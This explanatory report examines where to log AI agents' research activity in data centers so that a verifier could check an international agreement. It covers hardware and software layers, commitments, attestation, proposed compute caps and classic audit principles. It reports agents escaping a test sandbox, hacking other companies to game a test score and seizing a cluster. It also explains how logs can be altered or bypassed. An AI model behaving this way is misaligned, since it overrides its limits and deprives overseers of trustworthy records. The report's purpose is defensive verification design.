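# Where to log AI research activity in a data center

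## The layers of an AI data center and the parties who run them

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. A growing part of the work inside is research on AI itself, and AI agents do more and more of it. An agent is a language model that uses tools to write and run code, reads the output and chooses a next step, over and over, with little human help. If governments ever agreed to restrict this kind of research, each would need records to know what agents in the others' data centers had been doing. The records could come from the chips, the network, the software that starts jobs or the agents' own software. How much the records reveal, and who can fake them, depends on which of these sources they come from.

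### What automated AI research looks like

In early 2026, for example, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, used a coding agent to make a small language model train faster. The agent repeatedly changed the training code, ran an experiment and looked at the result. It ran 700 experiments in two days, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that helped, OODA Loop reports. Karpathy then applied those changes to a somewhat larger model and got an 11% speed-up in training, according to Fortune (2026).

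The large AI companies do this with far more computing. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and iterate on the open problem of how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents did better than human researchers. Anthropic also uses its model, Claude, for more ordinary work. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

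Fortune (2026) reported in September that, according to figures published by OpenAI, the median researcher there was using over $600 of computing a day to run agents by mid-August 2026, and those at the 90th percentile were using upwards of $7,000. Researchers often run several agents at once, while people still set priorities, assess results and decide what to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An agent with a big task can also start other agents and give them parts of it, so one request from a person may lead to hundreds of experiments that nobody individually asked for.

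### Why governments might restrict it, and whether they have

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They argued that no single company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players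 does best by defecting, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Fortune (2026) rightly called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, since the signers did not specify which research to slow or by how much. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has since examined their claims in detail. It warns that AI could gain abilities in fields such as hacking or biology faster than anyone can prepare defenses, that one company could pull far ahead with models it keeps to itself, and that companies could lose control of their models.

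There is already a real example of the last of these. Axios reported that on July 21, a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

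There is less agreement on how much automation speeds up AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its next generation. IFP found mixed evidence. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a steeper trend, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. Amodei's claim and Epoch AI's results do not necessarily conflict, since Amodei can see unreleased models that Epoch AI mostly cannot.

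As of early December 2026, no international agreement restricts automated AI research. The nearest thing is a dialogue between the United States and China. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The dialogue covers sharing testing methods and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that it contains no commitment to slow AI development.

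Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The AI agreement Bessent announced afterwards was about keeping humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

So far, limits on automated research exist only as proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests "speed limits" against full recursive self-improvement, set in American law rather than a treaty. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic had called in June for a global pause mechanism that countries could verify.

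Verification is a large part of what is missing. IFP argues that if governments wanted a reliable agreement today, they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centers down, because less drastic technical methods are immature and barely 50 people in the world work on them. Some groundwork has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check.

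### The parties

Two kinds of organization usually share an AI data center. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, builds AI models and runs the research agents. A cloud provider, such as Microsoft or Amazon, owns or runs the data center and rents computing to developers. Some companies, including Google, are both.

For the purposes of an agreement, the operator is whichever of these has to show that it complies, or both of them acting together with their government. The verifier is the party that checks. It might be a foreign government or an international inspectorate. (Within one country, the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to embed in AI companies would play a similar part.)

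Under a domestic law, it may be reasonable to treat the cloud provider as a neutral witness to what the developer does. This is much riskier between rival states, because a government that wanted to cheat could instruct both the provider and the developer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the working assumption that the party trying to defeat the checks is a well-resourced state.

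Scher and Thiergart also describe a way a verifier could use records, which they call compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the registry, for instance by re-running some of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust. The data center then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. They had large training runs in mind, where a violation would take many chip-hours. An agent's experiment can be over in minutes, so a restriction on automated research would also depend on records of what the small jobs were for.

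### The stack, from the chip upward

Engineers describe a data center's hardware and software as a stack, in which each layer relies on the ones beneath it. To illustrate the layers, suppose an agent tests whether a new optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model during training, works better than the old one. The test runs on 64 chips in eight servers for three hours.

1. The accelerator is the chip that does the arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, and its firmware is the built-in software that manages the chip's speed, power and memory. During the test the chip's counters show heavy multiplication and full memory, and give no hint of the reason.
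2. Each server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that manages power, sensors and firmware, and often a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and software. The BMC can log three hours of high power draw, and the DPU can log which machines the server exchanged data with through that card.
3. Network cables connect the chips to one another, the servers to storage and the building to the outside world. A device on the cables between the eight servers could copy the traffic, which comes in regular bursts as the chips combine their results after each training step.
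4. The operating system, usually Linux, starts programs and gives them memory and files, and where customers share a server, a hypervisor underneath divides the machine into several virtual ones. At this level the test is a set of running programs, with names, owners and a list of the files they opened.
5. The job scheduler assigns accelerators to queued jobs and records who ran what. Its log has an entry for the test, with an account, a job name, 64 accelerators, a start time and an end time.
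6. The inference gateway is the service through which programs send requests to a model and receive its answers. The agent depends on a model that runs on other chips, so the agent's instructions and the model's replies, including the code for the new optimizer, pass through the gateway as text.
7. The agent orchestration layer gives agents their tasks and tools and starts further agents. Its records can include the purpose of the test, which agent proposed it, who or what assigned the task and what the agent did with the result.

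This layered picture simplifies real data centers. The BMC and the cables sit beside the servers' main software more than underneath it, and the gateway and the orchestration layer are programs that need an operating system. The research also leaves two traces at the bottom of the stack, one on the chips that run the agent's model and another on the chips that run the experiment. Someone who looked only at the hardware would have trouble connecting the two.

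### Hashes, commitments and attestation

Several of the methods for protecting records use the same few ideas from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint for the file.

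A commitment is a fingerprint of some data that one party hands over now so that it cannot change the data later without being detected. For example, the operator could hash the scheduler's log every midnight, send the hash to the verifier and keep the log. Six months later, the verifier can ask for one day's log, hash it and compare the two hashes. If they match, nobody has altered the log since the operator hashed it, though the log may already have been false then. When the contents are easy to guess, the operator adds a secret random number before hashing, because the verifier could otherwise hash likely logs until one matched.

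Attestation addresses a different weakness, that the verifier does not know what software wrote the log. It is a signed statement by hardware about the firmware or software it is running. In a typical design, the manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip, and the chip hashes its software as it starts up. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip uses the key to sign that number and the hashes. The signature shows that the answer comes from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that it is not a recording of an older answer. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of the software it has approved.

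This arrangement depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that attest to their own location, and warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. A stolen key would let a cheater fake which software is running just as easily. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a determined state. Even a perfect attestation only identifies the program, so an approved scheduler will still log whatever job name the developer types in, even a false one.

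### Control at the bottom, meaning at the top

Whoever controls a layer can generally falsify the records made in that layer or any layer above it. For example, the operating system loads the scheduler's code, holds its data in memory and writes its log to disk, so a person who controls the operating system can rewrite the log without the scheduler detecting it. There are exceptions. Some processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it, and a verifier who already holds a log's hash as a commitment can detect later changes to the log.

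Controlling a higher layer does not give someone control of the layers below it. Someone who controls only the agent software cannot edit the BMC's power readings, but they can still choose what work to send to the chips and make one kind of job look like another.

Despite that advantage, the bottom layers can't hold all the records, because they record nothing about a computation's purpose. Suppose an agreement capped the share of computing that goes to experiments designed by AI. Such a cap is plausible, since IFP wants companies to publish the ratio between AI-designed and human-designed experiments. An accelerator performs the same multiplications whether a person or an AI designed the experiment. The orchestration layer may well record which it was in a single line of text, but the developer wrote the program that produces the line and can make it print something else. Security researchers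 use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a low layer observes and what a verifier needs to know.

According to IFP, OpenAI's models took over one of the company's own computing clusters in the July incident. Agents that can do that could presumably also edit the cluster's logs, so a developer that intends to keep honest records might unknowingly hand over false ones.

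## Deciding what the records must show

A log helps a verifier only if it can show whether somebody broke a rule, so the designer of a logging scheme starts with the rules. For each rule, the designer imagines a violation and the most similar activity that the rule allows, then lists the facts that distinguish the two. The records must contain those facts, so the designer identifies them before asking which layer could supply them.

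The records also have to be complete. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, splits the check into confirming that the computing auditors can see went where the company claims and confirming that no computing is hidden from them. Lifland argues that nearly every restriction depends on both, because a company can get around almost any rule by breaking it on unmonitored chips. Any scheme therefore needs at least a list of the operator's chips and an account of every chip-hour.

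In a larger version of the invented optimizer test, the agent makes 400 calls over a few days to a language model, which writes the code and interprets the results. The agent also launches 12 training jobs, each on 64 accelerators for 5 hours, for a total of 3,840 accelerator-hours. The governments' choice of rule largely determines whether this work breaks it and what a verifier would have to see to find out.

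### Four rules, from the least meaning to the most

The easiest rule to write down is a limit on the size of training runs. Regulators measure size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a run performs. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US export rule of 2025 used 10²⁶, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025). The technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an agreement with much lower limits. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require declaration and approval for runs above 10²², according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026).

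An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. On these chips, the agent's 12 jobs total about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the developer wouldn't have to declare them.

To enforce a size limit, the verifier needs to know which jobs were training, how many operations each one performed and which jobs belonged to the same run, but not what the model was for. If the verifier couldn't link jobs, a developer could stop a big run every few hours, save the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and continue under a new job name. *Verifying Rules on Large-Scale NN Training via Compute Monitoring* (2023), an early paper on the records this takes, calls for snapshots of the weights during training and details of each run.

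A stricter agreement could allow only models on an agreed list, and only for inference (running a finished model to get answers from it). The verifier would then have to identify the model as well as count operations. A hash of the weights can identify the model, and the records would have to show that the chips ran those weights and did not change them. Under this rule, the agent's 12 jobs would be violations at any size, while its 400 calls would be allowed if the model is on the list.

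Cryptographers have made some progress on proving which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Each proof covers only its own response. An operator could produce valid proofs while training something else on other chips, so the records must still account for every chip-hour.

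A cap on the share of computing used for capabilities research, which makes AI more capable, is harder still. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to move computing from such research to customers and safety work. Their version on the AI Futures Project's blog sets the cap at 15%, and they roughly estimate there that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by a year.

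Because no single job breaks a cap, the verifier has to sort every workload in the company by purpose and then divide one total by another. A mislabeled customer service job therefore matters as much as a mislabeled experiment. The agent's 3,840 accelerator-hours would count toward the 15%, and so would the computing behind its 400 model calls, because Dean and Larsen include inference that serves capabilities research.

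The most demanding of the four rules bans agents from doing research of a named kind, for example on optimizers. A human researcher could submit the same 12 jobs, with the same code, without breaking the rule, so the records would have to show the subject of the research and who designed it. It can be unclear who the designer was. When Andrej Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days, Karpathy picked the project and the agent picked the experiments. A treaty would have to specify whether such work would count as human research if a person had approved each experiment, and the log would need a field for the information used to decide this.

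Some proposals combine several of these demands. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a deployment lag as a rule that a company may use only models at least a certain number of months old for AI research. To check compliance, the verifier needs to know which model was used, how old it is, and whether it was used for AI research. Lifland points out that a company could also do its research through its own public product, so that the work looked like customer traffic, or through a rival's product. The records would have to distinguish a company's own researchers from its customers. The post concludes that compute caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and that having both would be ideal. Having both makes sense as policy, but it would require about the most detailed records of any proposal here.

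### One experiment, seen from each layer

The optimizer test illustrates how wide the semantic gap can be. Suppose each accelerator reports nine counters, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. Over 3,840 accelerator-hours, that makes about 124 million readings, none of which includes the experiment's name. The job scheduler makes 12 entries for the same work, and these may include the name.

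Here is what one record from each layer might look like, with all the details invented.

| Layer | One sample record | Records for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 14:03:07, chip 417, 655 watts, 68 GB of memory in use, multiplication units 71% busy | About 124 million readings |
| Management controller (BMC) | 14:03, server R12-4, 8.2 kilowatts, air intake 24 °C | 28,800, at one per server per minute |
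| Network cable | 14:03:07.218, server R12-4 to server R12-5, 4,096 bytes, contents copied | Billions at least |
| Operating system | Process 88214, user "agent-svc", opened the file train.py | Thousands |
| Job scheduler | Job 55120, account "core-research", name "opt-test-07", 64 accelerators, 14:00 to 19:00 | 12 |
| Inference gateway | Call 212, internal key, model M, request: rewrite the update rule to use less memory | 400 |
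| Agent orchestration | Task 3391: find out whether optimizer B beats optimizer A. Assigned by agent 17. Launched jobs 55114 to 55125 | 1, plus a log of steps |

Taking readings more often would not identify the optimizer. A thousand readings a second would produce 124 billion readings, and none would include its name. Software that classifies workloads from power draw and chip counters can often recognize training. An analyst might also notice a drop in memory use, since some optimizers store fewer numbers per weight than others. But a smaller model or a different way of dividing the work among the chips would also reduce memory use.

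The copied network traffic contains more information than the counters. With enough of it, plus the code and the weights, a verifier could rerun part of the computation and confirm exactly what the chips did. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on this kind of evidence and lists several rules it could support, such as distinguishing inference from training and allowing only approved models for uses that aren't forbidden. To judge uses, a person or program has to read the text that went in and out of the model and decide what it was for, besides rerunning the computation.

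The last three rows of the table are easy to understand because people and agents wrote much of their content in words. But whoever submits a job picks its name, so the name can be vague or misleading. "Opt-test-07" could have been called "run7" or "safety-eval-07". The model calls also ran on different chips from the training jobs, so a reader has to link records from different layers to see that the 400 calls and the 12 jobs look like one piece of research.

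### What Dean and Larsen would log

Lifland calls the records that support a cap a "verified compute allocation disclosure". A company reports how it divided its computing among purposes, and an outside auditor checks the report. Dean and Larsen turned this idea into a list of log fields. Every workload gets an entry in a company database with its GPU-hours, chip type and time window, plus other fields that depend on the kind of work.

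| Workload | User | Model | Data | Transcript | Feeds into training? | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | No field | Code and datasets | No field | No field | Workloads and agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| External inference (customers) | API key or login | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with an exception | Yes | No field |
| Internal inference (staff and their agents) | API key | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with an exception | Yes | AI research jobs it launched |
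| Monitoring | Owner | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with an exception | No field | Workloads it monitors |

An API key is the code that identifies a program to the model's servers, and tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The exception covers zero data retention, where the company promises not to keep the text. The exception seems reasonable for a hospital's questions, but Dean and Larsen also allow it for internal inference, which is more worrying because an agent's instructions are often the clearest evidence of what an experiment was for.

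The links between entries are the most useful part for automated research. In the optimizer test, the internal inference entries would point to the 12 jobs, and each job's entry would point back to the agent that started it. An auditor who found one odd job could follow the links to the agent and then to whatever else it had launched. The field for whether inference feeds into training matters too, since a company can train its next model on a current model's answers.

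The log entries have no field for a job's purpose. One of Dean and Larsen's example entries is a research job by a user called "mchen" that used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, with a program named train.py and a dataset named web-mix-v9. The company decides afterward whether the job was capabilities research, using a mixture of AI and human classification. It then converts usage of different chips to a common unit, estimates how much computing sat idle and publishes the share that went to each use, perhaps every two weeks. In their example of a company without a cap, capabilities research takes 64% of the computing and serving customers takes 19%. The company would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen.

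A company could cheat on this basic version without much difficulty, and Dean and Larsen don't think it is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. That figure is an estimate for a process that no company has yet run. And if it means 6% of all computing, a company that reported the full 15% could be using 21% for capabilities research, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

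Dean and Larsen have American companies in mind. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under a California law, SB 53, and then moving to a channel that carries legal liability, such as financial disclosures. They hope that chief executives who are afraid of misreporting will police their own staff. A foreign government whose data centers are under inspection has no such fear, so in that case IFP's view that governments would have to resort to large-scale inspections looks more realistic than an error of 6%.

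### The trouble with "capabilities research"

Even an honest company with perfect logs would have to decide which computing counts as AI research. Dean and Larsen include any computing with "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also helps safety. The central cases are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports all this. They concede that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases.

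Dean and Larsen's wording leaves it unclear which research the cap covers. If "any" positive effect on capabilities makes a project capabilities research, then the cap covers a great deal of safety research. For example, the agents that Wen and colleagues built at Anthropic worked on supervising strong models with weaker ones, and a good solution would probably also help a company train more useful models. Yet Dean and Larsen exempt research with "minimal" effects on capabilities, which is a looser test than requiring no effect. A company's lawyers could use the difference between "any" and "minimal" to argue that a lot of computing is exempt.

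Dean and Larsen reply that the exact line matters little, so long as nobody can use the exempt computing to greatly improve capabilities. This is sensible, but the auditor then has to judge which uses would do that. Suppose the agent tests its new optimizer by training a classifier that detects misuse. The safeguards team owns the job, the dataset is full of harmful requests, and the job name can truthfully include the word "safety". But if the optimizer works, the company can use it to train its next big model the following week.

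Cases like this are a reason to keep the underlying material as well as the label. A record that reads "non-capabilities, 320 accelerator-hours" gives an auditor nothing to check. If the operator keeps the code, dataset and transcript and hands over a commitment to them, the auditor can dispute the label later, and the two sides can apply a new definition to old work. The drawback is that the operator must store its most valuable secrets in a form that somebody else may later ask to read.

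### Choosing a rule that low layers can check

A designer can also choose a rule that can be checked without knowing much about what the recorded activity means. The leading candidate is inference-only verification, which establishes that the monitored chips only run permitted models. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives it as an example of a claim that one country could prove to another. Inference-only verification is also part of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and set of recommendations in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The project's verification plan would start with inference only and add verified training later.

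Limiting the bandwidth of the cables out of each rack would hinder training across many racks much more than inference, and an inspector could check the cables without understanding training algorithms. When many racks of servers train one model together, they have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, a full update is a terabyte, while a question and its answer are usually a few kilobytes of text. If the cables could carry only 10 megabytes a second, the text would get through easily, but one full update would take more than a day. Developers can compress updates and exchange them less often, so a limit like this would slow training without making it impossible.

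The rule also requires fewer judgments than a cap, under which somebody has to classify thousands of jobs every week. With a list of permitted models, the parties argue about each model once, when they add it to the list, and after that the verifier compares hashes. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests that inference-only verification, if possible, could make a pause politically easier.

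Verification tools are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a pause agreed now would probably start with data centers switched off, and that verification tools would be the way to switch them on again. If so, the alternative to inference-only verification is leaving the chips off, so its faults are easier to accept.

In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) argues against placing all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification. Lui does not call the approach useless or want everyone to switch to verifying training. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers this arguably more technically demanding, but it would let some training continue.

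A size limit could be harder to check than a list of permitted models, even though, of the four rules, it depends least on knowing what a computation means. Under an inference-only rule any sign of training is a violation, whereas a size limit requires the verifier to measure training that is allowed. The inference-only rule is simpler because it bans a great deal of harmless work. At least on monitored chips, a company could not train a better misuse classifier, and a university could not train a small model for a class. Lui is right to worry about this, if only because governments may not tolerate so broad a ban for long.

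An inference-only rule can also permit activity that an agreement on automated research is meant to prevent. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* acknowledges that running a model may itself be dangerous if the model is already powerful enough. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* points out that the rule may not slow reinforcement learning much, because much of that process, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and learning from the results, is inference. A developer could legally have the model attempt millions of tasks on monitored chips and do the learning somewhere else.

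In the optimizer test, the rule would stop the 12 training jobs and leave the 400 model calls alone. The agent could still read papers, write code and plan experiments for later. Lifland warns of a "software overhang" if governments delay training runs without slowing software research. Unused ideas would build up, and progress would come in a burst when training resumed, or somebody would steal the ideas first. A complete ban on training would reduce the overhang, because agents couldn't test ideas on monitored chips. But each of the 12 jobs needs only 64 accelerators, or about eight servers, which are much easier to hide than the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training run.

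## Tests for judging a logging point

A logging point is any hardware or software that observes an activity and records it. Once a designer knows which facts the records must contain, they need to compare the logging points that could supply them. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong with a logging point.

1. Who could change an entry, or keep the logger from writing it?
2. Can the activity happen without passing this point?
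3. Can an outsider examine all the code and hardware that the verifier has to trust?
4. How much does the record reveal about the activity?
5. Does somebody other than the party under inspection control this point?

The questions about alteration, bypass and inspection are more than fifty years old, though their inventors had a different problem in mind.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Its advisers worried that a malicious user with a legitimate account could write a program to take over the operating system and read secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a defense called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to read a file, run another program or use a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user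 may do, and blocks it if it isn't listed.

Anderson set three conditions for such a mechanism. It must be tamperproof, the computer must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

The checker must be tamperproof because one that the user can alter is worthless. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) specifies that alteration by hand counts as much as alteration by a program, so a technician with physical access to the hardware is as much of a threat as a hacker. For a log, the condition has to rule out omitting or inventing entries as well as editing them.

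The monitor must always run because one unguarded route is enough for an attacker. Anderson argues that any programs exempt from the checks become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and small. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call a similar principle complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. If a data center server starts logging ten minutes after it boots, an agent as quick as Andrej Karpathy's could finish two experiments before logging begins. Complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify who made each request. If twenty agents share one account, a log of account names can't show which of them launched a job.

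The size of the security code matters because somebody has to inspect it line by line. Mistakes in it rarely show up in normal use because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, ordinary users don't try forbidden routes. Hiring a team to attack the system is no substitute for inspection. Anderson thought that if such a team failed to break in, its employer would learn only that the system's security was unknown. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the design to be public, so that skeptical users could check for themselves that it was adequate. A verifier from a rival state would probably be among the most skeptical users, but the operator and its suppliers may regard the code as a trade secret.

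Anderson's example of a failure was a Honeywell computer with an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check did not always apply. To read from a disk, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the check suspended. GCOS itself didn't qualify as the checker either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely, and several teams had already broken into it. A logger fails in the same way if the operating system can start work that the logger doesn't see, because the verifier then has to trust the operating system too.

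*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) still builds on all three conditions in its design for controlling AI agents that move money.

### Recording is weaker than blocking

A reference monitor stops a forbidden action, while a logger only records it. In *Towards a Secure and Efficient System for End-to-End Provenance*, McDaniel, Butler and colleagues (2010) still apply Anderson's conditions to a recorder, which they call a provenance monitor because it records the history, or provenance, of data. In *Hi-Fi*, Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues (2012) built a provenance monitor inside Linux that slowed most requests to the operating system by less than 1%.

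Pohly and colleagues point out that a missing log entry can hide the connection between two events, and a spurious one can wrongly implicate a program. If the log in the optimizer test lost the entry that linked the agent to its 12 training jobs, a verifier would see 12 jobs that a human researcher could have designed.

A record that arrives a day late is still good evidence if nobody could edit it in the meantime, whereas a monitor that runs a second late is useless because the program has already read the file. The delay does limit what a verifier can do with the evidence. If it arrives halfway through a training run of several months, the run can still be stopped. If it arrives after a short experiment has finished, there is nothing left to stop, and the developer keeps what it learned, such as which optimizer worked best.

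Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether reliable records of a break-in could replace stronger protection. They compared this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get at the papers only by wrecking the cabinet, so the owner will find out. They doubted that the idea suited computers, where a clever attacker can repair the damage and erase the record of it. The usual remedy is to send the record out of the attacker's reach. According to Pohly and colleagues, an attacker who takes over the core of the operating system can tamper with their recorder, but write-once storage can protect the entries made before the takeover, though later entries cannot be trusted.

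A logger can also break down, and the designer has to decide whether the machine keeps working when it does. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), written for US defense systems, lists several options for a log that has run out of space, including halting the computer and stopping logging. Operators would object strongly to halting, since a full disk could idle thousands of accelerators, but stopping the log would help anyone trying to cheat. An agreement could instead let the work continue and count every unrecorded chip-hour against the operator, which would at least remove the incentive to cause breakdowns deliberately.

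### When the owner is the suspect

A bigger difference from Anderson's problem is that, under an agreement on AI research, the suspect owns the building, employs the administrators and issues the user accounts. Anderson wanted to protect the computer's owner, the Air Force, from some of the computer's users, and the Air Force's honesty was not in question. The reference monitor could therefore rely on physical security, reliable identification of users and sound hardware. Anderson also wanted people with security clearances to write the critical code in a secure environment.

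The 1987 guide covers dishonest insiders, such as an administrator who switches the log off, corrupts some files and switches it back on. It recommends giving the log to a separate auditor, or letting one person switch it off but only another switch it back on. Dividing control this way is sensible inside a company, where two employees may well refuse to cheat together, but it achieves little if both take orders from a management or government that has decided to cheat.

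Who controls the log is a separate question from whether the developer can alter it. A cloud provider may keep its log on machines that the developer can't touch, but the provider isn't an independent keeper if the same government could instruct both companies.

Guidance on AI agents mostly assumes that the people who keep the log want it to be accurate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build the logs, organizations that deploy agents to protect the logs from tampering, and whoever runs the orchestration layer to keep the trail coherent when several agents or organizations are involved. That is good advice for a bank that wants to know what its own agents did, but under an agreement all of these parties could belong to the operator. *Right to History* (2026) rightly asks who guarantees that records exist and are complete, but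 it focuses on individuals who run agents on their own hardware and who, unlike an operator with a violation to hide, want the truth about what those agents did.

A later report from James P. Anderson Co., *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), comes closer to this problem. It describes a "clandestine user" who has seized control of the machine and can work below the level where the log collects its data. This user could also alter the operating system for a few minutes to suppress entries, which an analyst could hardly ever detect from the internal log alone. The report proposes an independent audit trail for each major component, preferably made by a small computer attached to it, so that an intruder would have to subvert many recorders instead of one. This doesn't protect an agreement if the operator runs all the recorders, because the operator can then alter the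 logs without breaking in.

### Why low layers cannot supply the purpose

Putting all the logging in cables and chips gives up a lot, although it is an attractive choice if the operator runs the high layers. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why. Its end-to-end argument is that some functions depend on knowledge that only the programs at the two ends of a communication have, so the network between them cannot perform those functions completely and correctly.

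"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. Even if the network checks every packet, the file may be damaged on a disk or in memory. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished copy back and compare its checksum, a short number computed from the contents, with the original's. Programmers at MIT relied on a network that checked data on each hop between machines. One machine had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while the data was in its memory, where no check applied. The fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

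Another example from the paper is closer to logging. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a receipt when a message reached the destination computer. These receipts were of little use to programs, which needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message. Only the program at the far end could provide that. A recorder on a network cable has the same limitation. It can establish that some code reached a server at 14:03, but that traffic may not show that an agent designed the experiment. This is the semantic gap again, and the paper's argument implies that better engineering at the low layer won't close it.

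The end-to-end argument shows which party knows the purpose of a computation, but that party may not report it honestly. *end to end arguments in system design* (2014), a blog post about the paper, advises asking who is responsible for a service and how far that party can trust the others involved. Here the verifier is responsible for getting an accurate record but can't trust the party that knows the purpose.

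Saltzer and colleagues allow for something similar in their discussion of encryption. They think that programs should encrypt their own messages, but that a network may also encrypt all traffic in case a misbehaving program tries to leak secrets. The network doesn't need to interpret the messages to do this. Low-level logs can be useful in much the same way. For example, power readings can show that chips were running when an operator claims they were off, even though the readings can't be used to identify an optimizer.

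### An ordinary application log

Suppose the developer's agent software adds a line to a text file whenever an agent calls a model or launches a job. The optimizer test would produce 412 lines, 400 for the calls and 12 for the jobs. The file is on a Linux server that the operator's staff administer. Many programs keep logs like this, and they are quite good for finding bugs.

It does best on what the record reveals. A line can state that agent 17 launched job 55120 to compare optimizer B with optimizer A. Recorders inside the operating system can't reveal as much. A sample entry from Hi-Fi gives the program run, the options typed and a number for the process that started it, which would be little help in working out why an agent wanted the result.

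The log file is easy to alter, because anyone with the administrator's password can open it and delete a line in a few seconds. The agent may be able to do so too if it runs under the same account as the logger. Sending the verifier a hash of the file every midnight would expose later edits, but the operator could still edit the file before midnight, or change the logging software so that it never writes certain lines.

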